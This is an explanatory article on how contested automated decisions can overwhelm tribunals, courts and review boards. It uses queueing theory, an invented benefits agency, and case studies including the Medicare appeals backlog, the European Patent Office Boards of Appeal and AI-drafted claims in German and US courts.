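# Fast AI decisions and slow human institutions: queues, triage, delegation and precedent

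## What the mismatch is and where it arises

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people that officials or employees once made, such as whether a visa applicant is eligible, how much care an elderly person receives or whether a post stays online. The initial ruling is called the first-instance decision. In much of public administration, and on some private platforms, the person affected can challenge it before human reviewers, which makes it a contested case. Courts, tribunals and review boards read evidence, hear arguments and give reasons, which can take months for a single case.

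A mismatch exists when people contest automated decisions faster than the body hearing their cases can decide them. The arrival rate, λ, is the number of new cases reaching the body per unit of time, and its capacity, μ, is the most it can decide in that time. The utilisation, ρ, is λ divided by μ. If ρ stays above 1, the backlog (cases filed but not yet decided) grows without limit. Because only contested decisions count, a system that makes ten million decisions a year causes no mismatch if hardly anyone objects, while a far smaller one can overload a two-member tribunal.

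The conditions for this mismatch are common in government. Canada's immigration department uses an automated system to sort applications for temporary resident visas, and *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), a study of that system, notes that it makes some positive eligibility determinations automatically. In Australia, automated processes help determine aged care funding, disability entitlements and unemployment payments, according to the independent MP Kate Chaney (2026). Platform moderation is another source of the mismatch. One appeals body, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026. Software that drafts claims is also adding to demand. The particular danger of automation is that one fault repeats. The OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), advice from the office that drafts Australia's federal laws, lists "a large volume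 of inaccurate decisions made in a short period" among the risks.

One category of dispute can overload a court, whoever made the original decisions. The European Commission's *2026 EU Justice Scoreboard*, an annual comparison of national court systems, reports that Portugal's administrative courts received more cases in 2024, resolved a smaller share of them and took longer. It attributes all three changes at least partly to a very high number of residence-permit applications at a single court in Lisbon.

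### Throughput, latency and the pacing problem

The complaint that institutions are too slow for automated systems can mean three things. A body's throughput may be too low, meaning it finishes too few cases per unit of time. Its latency may be too high, meaning a case takes too long from filing to decision. Or the law itself may lag behind technology, which is called the pacing problem. The law professor Gary Marchant, in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), described it as "where the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation".

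An institution can increase its throughput without reducing its latency, because it can work on many cases at once. If each judge spends a year on a case, a court that goes from ten judges to a hundred will finish a hundred cases a year instead of ten, but every litigant will still wait a year. Court statisticians therefore measure the two separately. The European Commission uses the clearance rate, which is resolved cases divided by incoming cases, to show whether a court is keeping up. It estimates latency with disposition time, which is the number of cases pending at the end of a year divided by the number resolved during it, multiplied by 365.

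The Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, has a throughput problem but no obvious latency problem. Its *2024 Annual Report* records 558,235 appeals, a third more than in 2023, and 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals. Of those decisions, 31 were summary decisions, a short form used when Meta reverses itself after the Board raises a case. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board will take on more cases and make decisions faster* gives targets, rather than measured times, of 90 days for a standard decision and between 48 hours and 30 days for an urgent one. Meeting these targets would not help the appeals that the Board never selects, because they never join a queue. A co-chair, Michael McConnell, anticipated this, saying in Fortune (2020) that volume would make it "impossible for the board to decide every case". A later critic, quoted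 in Dawn (2025), said effective oversight "would have to be a lot bigger and a lot faster". A bigger Board would decide more appeals, but speed alone might only bring the same few decisions sooner.

Italy's first-instance administrative courts resolve more cases than they receive, but they are still slow. According to CEPEJ (2025), the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice, their clearance rate was 125% in 2024 and had been above 120% every year since 2014. The delay persists because new cases share the courts' time with an old backlog. As that backlog has shrunk, disposition time has roughly halved, from 984 days in 2014 to 483 in 2024, but it is still above the EU median of 327.

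An Australian tax case shows the law lagging in a court that was keeping up with its work. Joseph Pintarich owed about $1.16 million, including roughly $335,000 in interest, and asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An officer entered some details into a template, and a computer generated a letter agreeing to accept $839,115.43, described in the letter as including interest. Pintarich paid it. The officer had never read the letter, and in 2016 the tax office agreed to cancel only a very small part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the letter had already settled the matter. A single judge of the Federal Court of Australia rejected that argument in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2017), and an appeal bench decided the case nine months later, less than three months after hearing it.

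In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the appeal judges in the Federal Court of Australia agreed that the letter, on its natural reading, cancelled the interest, but the majority held that nobody had made a decision. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that the majority applied a two-part test that requires a mental process, which the officer had not gone through. The test came from a 1999 case about a refugee tribunal, whose member had signed the ruling personally. Justice Kerr dissented, pointing out that people can make decisions without explicit mental engagement, and decisions that do not match their intentions. If courts apply the majority's test to a fully automated output, there may be no decision for anyone to enforce or contest. More judges would not have changed that result, but Parliament can change it through legislation.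 According to the OPC guidance, a system that makes an administrative decision under legislation needs express authority in the legislation.

People invoke the pacing problem more often than they demonstrate it. Bennett Moses observes in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* that people who claim law is failing to keep up usually don't define keeping up, and that most new technology doesn't require the law to catch up. The law of murder, for example, applies whatever weapon is used. On that view, anyone alleging a pacing problem should name the rule that has stopped working. In Pintarich's case, it is the requirement that a decision involve a mental process.

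### Bodies that decide cases and bodies that make rules

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), an article on AI and American administrative law, separates rulemaking, which sets standards for everyone, from adjudication, which applies standards to individuals. Throughput and latency are clearest in adjudication. A legislature can pass twice as many laws without hearing any more individual cases, though a single law may resolve thousands of them.

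When a court adjudicates a dispute, a claimant files, the other side answers, both produce evidence, and a judge gives a ruling that the loser can often appeal. If the defendant never answers, many courts can rule for the claimant by default, and here a shortage of capacity causes harm that is hard to notice. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) audited 188 debt-collection cases in which an American court had granted default judgment. In 10% of them, inconsistencies in the file should have reduced the sum the debt buyer requested. The court had finished these cases, so a backlog figure would not have revealed the problem.

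An administrative tribunal does similar work in one field, usually with specialist members and simpler procedure. In *Law at the speed of innovation*, the US magistrate judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell describes one such tribunal, the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission. When an agency issues a workplace safety citation and the employer contests it, a judge at the commission interprets the law and resolves the dispute. The judges cannot write or enforce the safety regulations, so they cannot amend a faulty one even if it leads to the same dispute a thousand times.

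Ethics boards vary more. A research ethics board typically discusses a proposal at a meeting and approves it, refuses it or asks for changes. The Oversight Board, a related body, hears disputes after the event. Users must first exhaust Meta's own appeals, as the Oversight Board's *How we do our work* explains. A committee of members then picks cases by majority vote, and a five-member panel decides each one. The ruling binds Meta unless carrying it out could break the law. The Board also plays a part in rulemaking by attaching recommendations about Meta's policies to its decisions. Meta must respond to these publicly within 60 days but may decline them.

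When a legislature makes rules, each stage between the problem and the statute can take months. Australia's effort to regulate automated decision-making is a current example. In July 2023, a royal commission reported on Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme that wrongly assessed at least 450,000 people as owing the government money, and recommended a legal framework for automated decision-making. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) records a public consultation that opened in November 2024 and closed in January 2025. In July 2026, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, the Attorney-General was still responsible for leading the framework's development. Kate Chaney MP introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026, and her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) says the framework "still doesn't exist". The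 government was unlikely to support the bill because it was preparing its own safeguards.

Some of that delay has a purpose. The American Academy of Actuaries notes that regulators who act early know little about how a technology will develop, and risk writing rules that are too broad or too narrow, or rules for a product that soon disappears.

A citizens' assembly usually advises the people who make rules. A government or parliament sets the question, and organisers choose residents by lot so that the group resembles the population. The members hear from experts and interested parties, deliberate over several meetings and vote on recommendations, which the government or parliament can adopt or ignore. An assembly might usefully consider which errors a benefits system should try hardest to avoid, but it would be poorly suited to deciding one claimant's appeal.

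### Why capacity is hard to buy

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on the human review of AI output, argues that hiring more reviewers increases capacity linearly at best, while their workload can grow at a compound rate. The argument applies to work in which errors do serious harm, no mechanical check can establish the right answer, a person or organisation is accountable for mistakes, and anyone may submit material. Many appeals against official decisions roughly fit this description, although a tribunal's workload grows at a compound rate only if the number of challenges does.

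Even linear growth can be slow. Italy had 6,939 professional judges in 2014 and 7,188 in 2024, a rise of under 4%. Part of that rise reflects a change in counting, because CEPEJ has included administrative judges only since 2018. Support staff grew by about 30%, with the same change in counting. Clerks and researchers can do some of a judge's work, but the judge still has to decide the case.

A review body may also depend on money from the company it reviews. Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust, and in 2024 it added $30 million to fund the Board through 2027. The Board still reported budget cuts in the same annual report that recorded the 33% rise in appeals. The trust gives the Board some protection from Meta, but the Board's budget isn't tied to the number of appeals.

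Deliberation also takes up much of the time, and it is what people want when they appeal. Dominguez Braswell describes American courts and legislatures as "contemplative, cautious, and process driven" by design. A tribunal could double its output by halving the time it gives each case, but if it kept cutting that time, its members would eventually no longer be reviewing the cases.

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, describe how that happens in software teams where AI agents produce code and a person must approve each change. G is the rate at which decisions needing approval appear, and H is the rate at which a person can meaningfully verify them. While G is no greater than H, the reviewer can examine the code. As G rises past H, the time available for each decision shrinks, and once G exceeds some multiple of H, which they call τ, the reviewer approves changes because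 the automated tests passed. The approval record looks the same in both cases. They do not measure τ and say their argument does not need a value for it, so the argument cannot show whether any particular court has reached that point. It does give a reason to distrust a tribunal that clears a sudden surge of cases with no extra staff, since a capacity figure is useful only if it counts cases that somebody has examined.

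### An invented agency

The remedies are easier to compare using one set of numbers. The agency below and all the figures in the table are invented. An AI model makes the agency's initial decisions about benefits, and a human tribunal hears challenges to them.

| Quantity | Per year |
|---|---:|
| First-instance decisions | 1,000,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 50,000 |
| Contested cases (λ) | 30,000 |
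| Contested cases in which the decision was wrong | 12,000 |
| Contested cases in which the decision was right | 18,000 |
| Wrong decisions that nobody contests | 38,000 |
| Cases the tribunal can decide (μ) | 20,000 |

The error rate, meaning the share of all first-instance decisions that are wrong, is 5%. Only 3% of decisions are challenged, but this brings the tribunal 30,000 cases a year, and it can decide only 20,000. Its utilisation is therefore 1.5, and the backlog grows by 10,000 cases a year. A challenge rate of 2% would be enough to use all of the tribunal's capacity.

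Suppose the tribunal hears 20,000 of the year's challenges, chosen at random, and decides every one correctly. It overturns 8,000 decisions, so its reversal rate (the share of reviewed challenges in which the original decision falls) is 40%. That is eight times the error rate, because people in this example contest 24% of the wrong decisions and about 2% of the right ones. Someone who saw only the tribunal's results would think the model far worse than it is. Judging by the 8,000 corrections, they might also think the tribunal was coping, even though 42,000 of the year's wrong decisions still stand. A tribunal that heard every challenge would correct 12,000 wrong decisions and leave the 38,000 that nobody contested.

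There are five main ways to respond. Adding capacity means paying for more people, or better tools for them, until the tribunal can decide at least 30,000 cases a year. Triage means choosing which of the 30,000 it hears, in what order and how thoroughly. Delegation gives some of the deciding or reviewing to a cheaper or faster decision-maker, which may be another machine. Precedent lets the ruling in one case settle similar later cases, and if the agency also applies the ruling to its past decisions, it can reach some of the 38,000. Slowing the system means limiting how many decisions the model makes, or how soon they take effect, so that the tribunal can keep up with the challenges.

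## Queues: how backlogs form and how they have been cleared

A backlog can form even when a body has enough capacity on average, because cases arrive unevenly. Almost all of the delay at a large tribunal comes from overload, which means that cases arrive faster than the tribunal can decide them (utilisation above 1), while at a small board chance variation also causes delay.

### Overload and Little's law

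The basic equation of queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, is Little's law:

L = λW

In Little's law, L = λW, L is the average number of cases pending, λ is the arrival rate and W is the average time a case spends in the system. If 100 cases arrive each month and each takes six months, about 600 are pending at any moment. The law holds whatever order the body hears cases in and however much they vary in length, provided that over the long run as many cases leave as arrive. Disposition time is W calculated from the same equation, using the rate at which a court resolves cases in place of λ.

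When a tribunal is overloaded, its backlog grows by the difference between the cases it receives and the cases it decides. The invented tribunal in the previous section receives λ = 30,000 challenges a year and can decide μ = 20,000, so ρ = 1.5. If it starts with no backlog, (λ − μ)t cases are waiting after t years, or 10,000 for each year of overload. If it hears cases in the order they arrive, a new case must wait for all of these to be decided, which takes (λ − μ)t/μ years, or (ρ − 1)t. After three years, 30,000 cases are waiting and a new case waits 1.5 years. Each further year of overload adds six months to the wait.

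The tribunal's statistics would show a wait of only one year, because at the end of the third year it is deciding cases that people filed at the end of the second, when the queue was shorter. Average processing times always describe people who joined the queue earlier, so they understate a new claimant's wait while a backlog is growing.

Delays continue after the overload ends. Suppose challenges fell to 20,000 in the fourth year. The tribunal would keep up with new cases, but the backlog of 30,000 would remain and everyone would still wait 1.5 years (by Little's law, 30,000 = 20,000 × 1.5). To shrink the backlog, the tribunal must decide more cases than it receives. If 30,000 challenges kept arriving each year, clearing the backlog over three years would take 40,000 decisions a year, twice the tribunal's original capacity. Once the backlog was gone, a quarter of the enlarged tribunal would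 have nothing to do. This is a reason to clear old cases with temporary staff, and it helps explain why governments hesitate to hire enough permanent staff.

### Small boards and chance

The simplest model of a queue with random arrivals is called M/M/1. The two Ms stand for "memoryless", a particular kind of randomness in both the arrivals and the time each case takes, and the 1 means that a single decision-maker handles one case at a time. When λ is below μ, the average time from filing to decision is:

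W = 1/(μ − λ)

Take an invented ethics board that can decide 20 cases a year.

| Cases arriving per year | Utilisation | Average time to decision | Average number pending |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 15 | 0.75 | 2.4 months | 3 |
| 18 | 0.90 | 6 months | 9 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 1 year | 19 |

An average case takes the board about 18 days of work, and the rest of the time is waiting. The board has enough capacity in the long run, but an increase from 18 to 19 cases a year doubles the delay because the board cannot save unused time for later. If no cases arrive in March, it loses that month's capacity, and if four arrive in April, three of them must wait.

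Such chance variation has little effect on a large tribunal. Under the model's assumptions, a board that expects 19 cases a year and can decide 20 will typically get four or five more or fewer than it expects. A tribunal that expects 19,000 and can decide 20,000 will typically be out by only about 140. Both run at 95% of capacity, but the tribunal has many members working in parallel, so if chance were the only cause of delay, its average case would wait less than nine hours for a free member. If a tribunal of that size has a wait of a year, it is or has been overloaded, or its procedure is slow.

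The model assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, that the time needed for each case varies widely around a fixed average, that the board hears cases in order, and that nobody gives up. Real waits can be shorter or longer than this model predicts. If every case took exactly the same time, the wait before a hearing would halve. Boards also speed up when they see a queue, and claimants withdraw, both of which shorten waits. But challenges to an automated system are unlikely to be independent, because one fault can produce hundreds of wrong letters in the same week, and such bursts make queues longer than the formula predicts. The formula also gives a long-run average, which a board that started with no backlog and received 19 cases a year would take decades to approach. The table is useful in practice as a warning against planning to run a small board near full capacity.

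### Priest's argument that delay limits demand

These calculations treat the arrival rate as fixed. The law professor George Priest argued in 1989 that it depends on the delay in private lawsuits, where the parties can settle instead of going to court. A plaintiff compares a settlement now with a judgment later, and the longer the judgment takes, the less it is worth today. Bielen, Peeters and colleagues (2017), in *Backlogs and Litigation Rates*, write the present value of an award a, paid after t years, as ae^(−rt), where r is the plaintiff's annual discount rate. At 5%, a certain award of $10,000 is worth about $8,600 if it takes three years and $9,500 if it takes one, so a plaintiff offered $9,000 would settle if the wait were three years but sue if it were one.

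If a government hires judges and the delay falls, some disputes that would have settled go to court instead, and the delay rises again towards what Priest called a congestion equilibrium. The new equilibrium may be lower than the old one, so hiring judges can still help, but the delay will fall by less than a planner who assumes constant demand would expect.

George and Guthrie (2004), in *Induced Litigation*, compare adding judges to building roads that then fill with new traffic. They imagine a court that receives 1,100 cases a year and has ten judges, who together decide 1,000. Two more judges would raise its capacity to 1,200 and let it clear its backlog, but only if the shorter wait attracts no new cases. George and Guthrie still favour more judges, along with more ways to resolve disputes outside court, because they want people with good claims to pursue them.

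Evidence for the effect is mixed. *The duration of personal injury litigation* (2000) found strong evidence that filings rose in the court it examined, but no evidence that the trial rate rose. Extra filings that settle before trial take much less of a judge's time, so a rise in filings may not restore the whole delay.

Bielen and colleagues tested the theory on 36 European countries, using figures for every second year from 2006 to 2012. They compared the number of civil and commercial cases filed per head with the number pending per judge. In the most litigious countries, where judges were also highly independent, 64 more pending cases per judge were associated with a fall of about 36% in filings. They found no such effect in countries with little litigation. They suggest that people there sue only over important matters, which they will pursue despite a delay.

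Heavy litigation also causes backlogs, which makes the direction of cause hard to establish. Bielen and colleagues reply that this would tend to hide the effect they found, so the true effect may be larger. A bigger difficulty in applying their result to automated decisions is that they excluded administrative cases (disputes between citizens and public authorities).

India supplies better evidence on the effect of adding a judge. Rao (2022), in *Frontline Courts As State Capacity*, used 6 million case records from 195 district courts between 2010 and 2018. Indian judges rotate between courts every two or three years regardless of each court's backlog, and many posts are vacant, so courts gain and lose judges at close to random times. With each added judge, a court resolved about 200 more cases a year, and new filings offset very little of the gain. But litigants may not have noticed the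 improvement, because the courts had been resolving only about 13% of their workload each year and the typical increase in judges raised that by about two percentage points. Priest's effect might still appear in a court that went from slow to fast.

Institutions can also use extra capacity to make better decisions instead of more of them. In 2012, Israel appointed six senior registrars in two of its six magistrates' court districts, which substantially reduced the civil caseload per judge. Engel and Weinshall found that judges in those districts put more resources into each case, and that plaintiffs won more often and recovered more of what they claimed. If the heavier caseload had been causing mistakes, the appointments were worth the money, but clearance rates would not measure that benefit.

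Unlike Priest's plaintiff, someone appealing against a benefits decision usually gets no settlement offer, so the alternative to appealing is to accept the decision. Filing may also cost very little, especially if AI writes the appeal. For both reasons, delay would probably deter fewer people than in a private lawsuit, though a three-year wait could easily persuade someone not to appeal. In the invented example, people leave 38,000 wrong decisions and 932,000 right ones uncontested each year. If the tribunal expanded its capacity to 30,000 cases a year and the shorter wait raised the challenge rate from 3% to 3.5%, it would receive 35,000 cases and start falling behind again. Whether that counts as a failure depends on how many of the extra 5,000 challenges concerned wrong decisions.

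### The Medicare appeals backlog

Medicare, the US public health insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people, allows hospitals and other providers to appeal when it refuses a payment or takes one back. After two lower levels of review, they can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge at the Office of Medicare Hearings and Appeals (OMHA), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The law gives the judge 90 days to decide.

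In the early 2010s, contractors who audited past payments added to the denials, and providers appealed. OMHA's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2019 Congressional Justification* records a 1,222% rise in appeals between fiscal years 2010 and 2014. The average appeal took 94.9 days in 2009, already slightly over the limit. Eli's Hospice Insider's *Know Your Facts* puts the average at 547 days in 2015, and HomeCare (2017) reported 1,082 days for the third quarter of 2017. More than 886,000 appeals were pending in 2015, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare appeals backlog down more than 52% since 2015, HHS reports*.

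The bottleneck in Medicare appeals in late 2016 was the third level of review, the Office of Medicare Hearings and Appeals (OMHA). HME News' *HHS details status of appeals backlog* (2017) reports that the first two levels were meeting their deadlines and had no backlog. OMHA could decide about 92,000 appeals a year but was receiving more than that every 24 weeks, so its utilisation was above 2. With more than 650,000 appeals pending, a provider who filed then faced a wait of about seven years at that capacity. Appeals decided in 2016 had taken less than two and a half years on average, because they were filed when the queue was much shorter. Faster review at the first two levels would only have sent cases to OMHA's judges sooner.

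The American Hospital Association and three hospitals sued HHS over the delay in 2014. *HHS Must Put End To Medicare Appeals Backlog* (Kennedy, 2016) reported that a federal judge approved the association's timetable for eliminating the backlog by 2021 in December 2016. In November 2018 the court extended the deadline to the end of fiscal year 2022 and set interim targets. HFMA, an association for healthcare finance staff, lists the required reductions as 19%, 49%, 75% and finally 100% from a starting figure of 426,594 appeals. The table compares the resulting limits with the numbers of pending appeals in HHS's *Medicare Appeals Dashboard* (2021) and *Medicare Appeals Dashboard* (2022).

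| End of fiscal year | Appeals pending | Limit under the 2018 order |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2017 | 578,683 | none |
| 2018 | 417,198 | none |
| 2019 | 292,517 | about 345,500 |
| 2020 | 165,263 | about 217,600 |
| 2021 | 60,062 | about 106,600 |

HHS beat each target comfortably. But the backlog had already fallen by more than half from its peak before the 2018 order, so the order cannot explain the whole recovery. The lawsuit may have put pressure on HHS and Congress earlier, however.

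Money for judges made a large difference. Congress paid for 170 teams, each led by an administrative law judge, according to the American Hospital Association (2022). HealthLeaders reports that OMHA hired about 80 more judge-level staff. The backlog fell by more than 100,000 appeals in each of the fiscal years 2019, 2020 and 2021. OMHA had the capacity for only about 92,000 appeals in 2016, so hearings at that rate could not have produced those falls even if no new appeals had arrived. The American Hospital Association (2021) judged that most of the reduction appeared to come from more decisions by OMHA.

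HHS also disposed of appeals without full hearings. JD Supra describes settlement conferences, statistical sampling of claims and a scheme for discussing and reopening disputes by telephone, though it notes that these did not suit every provider. In HHS's figures, the low-volume appeals category accounts for 20,817 cases removed in fiscal year 2018 and 5,784 in 2019, much less than the backlog's total fall in either year.

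Becker's Hospital Review reports that appeals involving recovery audit contractors, the firms that look for past overpayments, fell from nearly 50,000 at the end of 2015 to 774 in 2018. OMHA was adding judges during the same period, so it is hard to say how much either change would have achieved alone.

By the first quarter of fiscal year 2022, only 52,641 appeals were pending. The association told the court that September that it would accept a modest extension of the deadline, provided HHS still had to eliminate the backlog. By the end of the litigation, HHS had cut the backlog by 99.84%, to a little more than 600 appeals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *HHS got rid of most of Medicare appeal backlog*. The episode gives Priest's theory little support, because filings rose sharply while the delay was growing, and no surge of new appeals undid the recovery. But it isn't a clean test of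 the theory, because the number of denials changed at the same time.

### The European Patent Office's Boards of Appeal

The European Patent Office examines patent applications and hears objections to patents it has granted. Its Boards of Appeal review those decisions. The number of appeals pending for more than 24 months fell from 4,208 at the end of 2020 to 234 in December 2025, according to the EPO Boards of Appeal's *Management report of the President of the Boards of Appeal for 2025* (2026). The total pending fell from 8,280 to 2,220 over the same period. Disposition time, calculated from these totals and the number of cases settled in each year, fell from about 1,000 days to 306.

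The boards settled more cases than they received in every one of those years.

| Year | New technical appeals | Settled | Pending at year end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2020 | 2,059 | 3,013 | 8,280 |
| 2021 | 2,245 | 3,395 | 7,131 |
| 2022 | 2,660 | 3,576 | 6,216 |
| 2023 | 2,049 | 3,358 | 4,907 |
| 2024 | 1,497 | 3,017 | 3,387 |
| 2025 | 1,477 | 2,646 | 2,220 |

The European Patent Office's Boards of Appeal began by adding people. Their *Management Report 2023* (2024) records 39 extra posts, approved in 2018 and 2019 for a limited period. The boards never filled more than 23 at once, and by the end of 2023 they were using six. The number of cases settled per month of a technical member's time also rose by 29.7% between the start of 2017 and the end of 2023, counting only cases in which the board had taken some action. The boards credit better planning, video hearings, new rules of procedure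 and a change in fees.

The rules and fees worked by encouraging appellants to withdraw. Under rules that took effect in 2020, a board sends the parties a fuller written communication before the hearing. Appellants who then expect to lose can withdraw, and since April 2020 they have had more opportunities to recover part of the fee. Withdrawals after a board's first communication rose from 20% in 2017 to 38% by the end of 2023. In 2023, about 1,070 of the 3,358 settled cases ended when the appellant withdrew after a substantive communication, and about 460 more ended without a decision for other reasons.

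A company with a patent lawyer usually makes an informed choice when it withdraws at that stage. A tribunal that used the same method for benefits appeals would save time in the same way, but a claimant without a lawyer might mistake a provisional view for a final decision and abandon a good case.

The other major cause was a 44% fall in new appeals between 2022 and 2025. If appeals had stayed at the 2022 level and the boards had settled as many cases as they did, about 5,200 would have been pending at the end of 2025 instead of 2,220. That would still have been 3,100 fewer than in 2020, so by this estimate the boards' output accounts for roughly half of the improvement and the drop in new appeals since 2022 for the other half.

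The boards say their workload depends heavily on how much the patent office's own departments produce, whereas on Priest's theory, faster decisions should have attracted more appeals. The departments that hear oppositions slowed down in 2023, as the boards had expected. Appeals by applicants fell by 38% that year, which the boards had not forecast. An appeals body can plan its own staffing, but the number of appeals it receives depends in large part on the people or machines making the first decisions. Since 2024, the boards have met regularly with the patent office to learn what workload to expect.

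Even at this size, the boards have the small-board problem to some extent. The 22 specialised technical boards received 1,477 new cases in 2025, or about 67 each. At the end of the year, a quarter of the pending cases in physics and electricity were more than 24 months old, compared with about 5% in mechanics and chemistry. Since 2023 the chairs have been able to move cases between boards by agreement, and they moved about 200 in the first year.

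In the M/M/1 model, two separate boards that each receive 18 cases a year and can decide 20 take an average of six months per case. If they shared one queue, the average would fall to a little over three months with no extra staff, because neither board would sit idle while the other had cases waiting. Sharing works only where members of one board understand the other's technology.

Faster work could mean less careful work, and the boards' totals can't rule that out. A party who believes a board seriously breached its rights can petition the Enlarged Board, the highest of the boards. It settled 47 such petitions in 2025 and found two allowable. The low number is mildly reassuring about procedure, but it is weak evidence of whether the boards decided the patent cases correctly.

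The boards had a backlog in 2020, but at the 2025 rates of arrival and settlement, they would run out of pending cases in less than two years. Their staff fell from 230 to 218 during 2025, and their president has named the level of incoming work as a challenge for the next term.

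## AI-written claims and the rise in demand on courts and agencies

The number of appeals a tribunal receives depends partly on how much work it takes to write one. Many people with valid claims have never filed them, because they didn't know they qualified, couldn't follow the procedure or couldn't face the paperwork. A chatbot can now explain the rules, suggest a claim and draft the letter in minutes. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) uses the term "agentic flooding" for an AI-driven surge in the number or complexity of requests that substantially strains a public service. Its definition of AI agents includes ordinary chatbots that can search the web.

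The simplest explanation is that people file when they expect to gain more than filing costs them. Suppose someone has a 40% chance of recovering $500, so an appeal is worth $200 on average. If preparing it would take a day that they value at $250, they won't appeal. If a chatbot cuts the cost to $20, they will, but so will someone with only a 5% chance, whose appeal is worth $25. Few people calculate like this, but demand often rises when a service becomes easier to use. Schmitz and colleagues cite a Boston app for requesting city services, which led to 33% more reports.

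AI can raise the arrival rate, λ, by increasing the number of requests, and it can also lower capacity, μ, by making each request take longer to read. If AI-written submissions made every case at the invented tribunal take 25% longer, its capacity would fall from 20,000 cases a year to 16,000. With the same number of appeals, the backlog would then grow by 14,000 cases a year instead of 10,000. Limiting each person to one appeal a year would not restore the lost capacity.

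### Evidence from public services

Schmitz and colleagues used language models to search 12 countries for public services flooded with AI-assisted requests, and a human reviewer checked the results. They narrowed 2,288 candidate services to 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions. Each case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, some evidence that demand had changed, and a public statement attributing the change to AI. Government officials made that attribution in 58 cases. In the other 26, it came only from outside sources, such as news outlets and professional publications.

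The closest real case to the invented agency is in Germany, where social courts hear disputes about benefits. Some courts largely attributed a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims, and some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. People had begun to contest more of the refusals that cost them money, but there was no evidence that they were more likely to win.

Requests became longer or more complex in 76 of the 84 cases and more numerous in 50, with both changes in 42. Cases with longer or more complex requests may be overrepresented, because officials can recognise a chatbot's prose in a long letter but not in a short form.

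The dataset can't show that AI caused the surges or how common they are. Only 25 of the cases include figures over time, and some of those figures started rising before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Officials with a backlog also have an incentive to blame something outside their control. Schmitz and colleagues describe the effects so far as moderate.

TechRadar's *Everyone's got a free lawyer* (November 2026) reports that public bodies in Britain describe a rise in both the number and length of complaints, with no extra budget for the staff who handle them. Many staff blame chatbots, which sometimes cite sources that are irrelevant or don't exist. Staff can see that letters are longer, but they can't easily tell whether someone would have complained without a chatbot.

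### Self-represented litigants in American courts

The best figures come from US federal courts, where researchers can count people who sue without a lawyer (pro se litigants). In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) examined more than 4.5 million non-prisoner civil cases. The share brought by pro se litigants stayed near 11% for about two decades, then rose to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year.

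| Self-represented federal civil cases | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of all cases | about 11% | 16.8% |
| Cases per year | 23,210 | 41,490 |
| Docket entries per case in the first 180 days | 16.9 | 23.3 |
| Outcome: dismissed by the judge | about 60% | 63% |
| Outcome: settled | about 20% | 23% |
| Outcome: lost | 19% | 13% |
| Outcome: won | under 1% | under 1% |

The "after" figures for cases cover fiscal year 2025, and the docket figure covers the second quarter of 2025. The outcomes are average shares of cases that ended within 180 days.

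A docket entry records a step in a case, such as a motion, a response or an order. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were generating 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than before ChatGPT. Entries per case had risen by 38%, so most of the increase came from the number of cases, which had nearly doubled. Entries per case also rose by 23% in cases with lawyers on both sides, perhaps because lawyers were using AI too.

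The courts have not visibly slowed down. About the same share of self-represented cases ended within 180 days as before the pandemic, so courts were finishing roughly twice as many within that period. Congress has authorised few new judgeships since 1990, so new judges can't explain the increase. Judges and their staff may have had time to spare, worked longer hours or given each case less attention. Shah and Levy's figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

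Shah and Levy found little sign that the new cases were worse, since the mix of outcomes barely changed. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) reports less favourable results after scoring complaints for three features of AI-generated prose: uniform sentence length, a varied vocabulary and words that chatbots overuse. Among complaints that plaintiffs wrote without a court template, judges dismissed 61.1% of those with high scores and 53.6% of the rest. The high-scoring complaints cited more legal authorities per thousand words, but their cases tended to end earlier, often before the defendant had answered.

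These findings are compatible. High-scoring complaints made up about a sixth of the finished cases in Cohen-Sasson's comparison, so a gap of 7.5 percentage points would raise the overall dismissal rate by little more than one point. Shah and Levy could easily have missed an effect of that size. Cohen-Sasson's result is provisional, because many recent cases are still pending and the finished ones tend to be those that ended quickly. The gap might exist because AI made the complaints weaker, or because it helped people file weak cases that they would once have abandoned.

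The increase was concentrated in disputes such as civil rights and consumer credit, where writing the complaint is a large part of the work. In Social Security cases, where people typically ask a court to review a benefits decision, the self-represented share was 2.3 percentage points lower after ChatGPT's release than before. The American surge is therefore weak evidence about benefits appeals, for which the German courts are a closer comparison.

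### Whether AI caused the increase

Shah and Levy ran Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, on 200 federal complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, 1% of those from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18% from early 2026. The sample includes complaints by lawyers, so the 18% figure is not the share of self-represented people who use AI. That share may well be higher, because the archive they sampled contains too few self-represented cases.

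Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the study Shah and Levy cite for Pangram's accuracy did not test it on legal text. It adds that detectors often wrongly flag the work of non-native English speakers and miss paraphrased AI text. The first objection is much weaker because Shah and Levy tested Pangram on 800 older complaints and got one false alarm. But that test does not measure how many AI-written complaints Pangram misses. If more non-native speakers have since begun to file, it also would not reveal whether Pangram wrongly flags their complaints.

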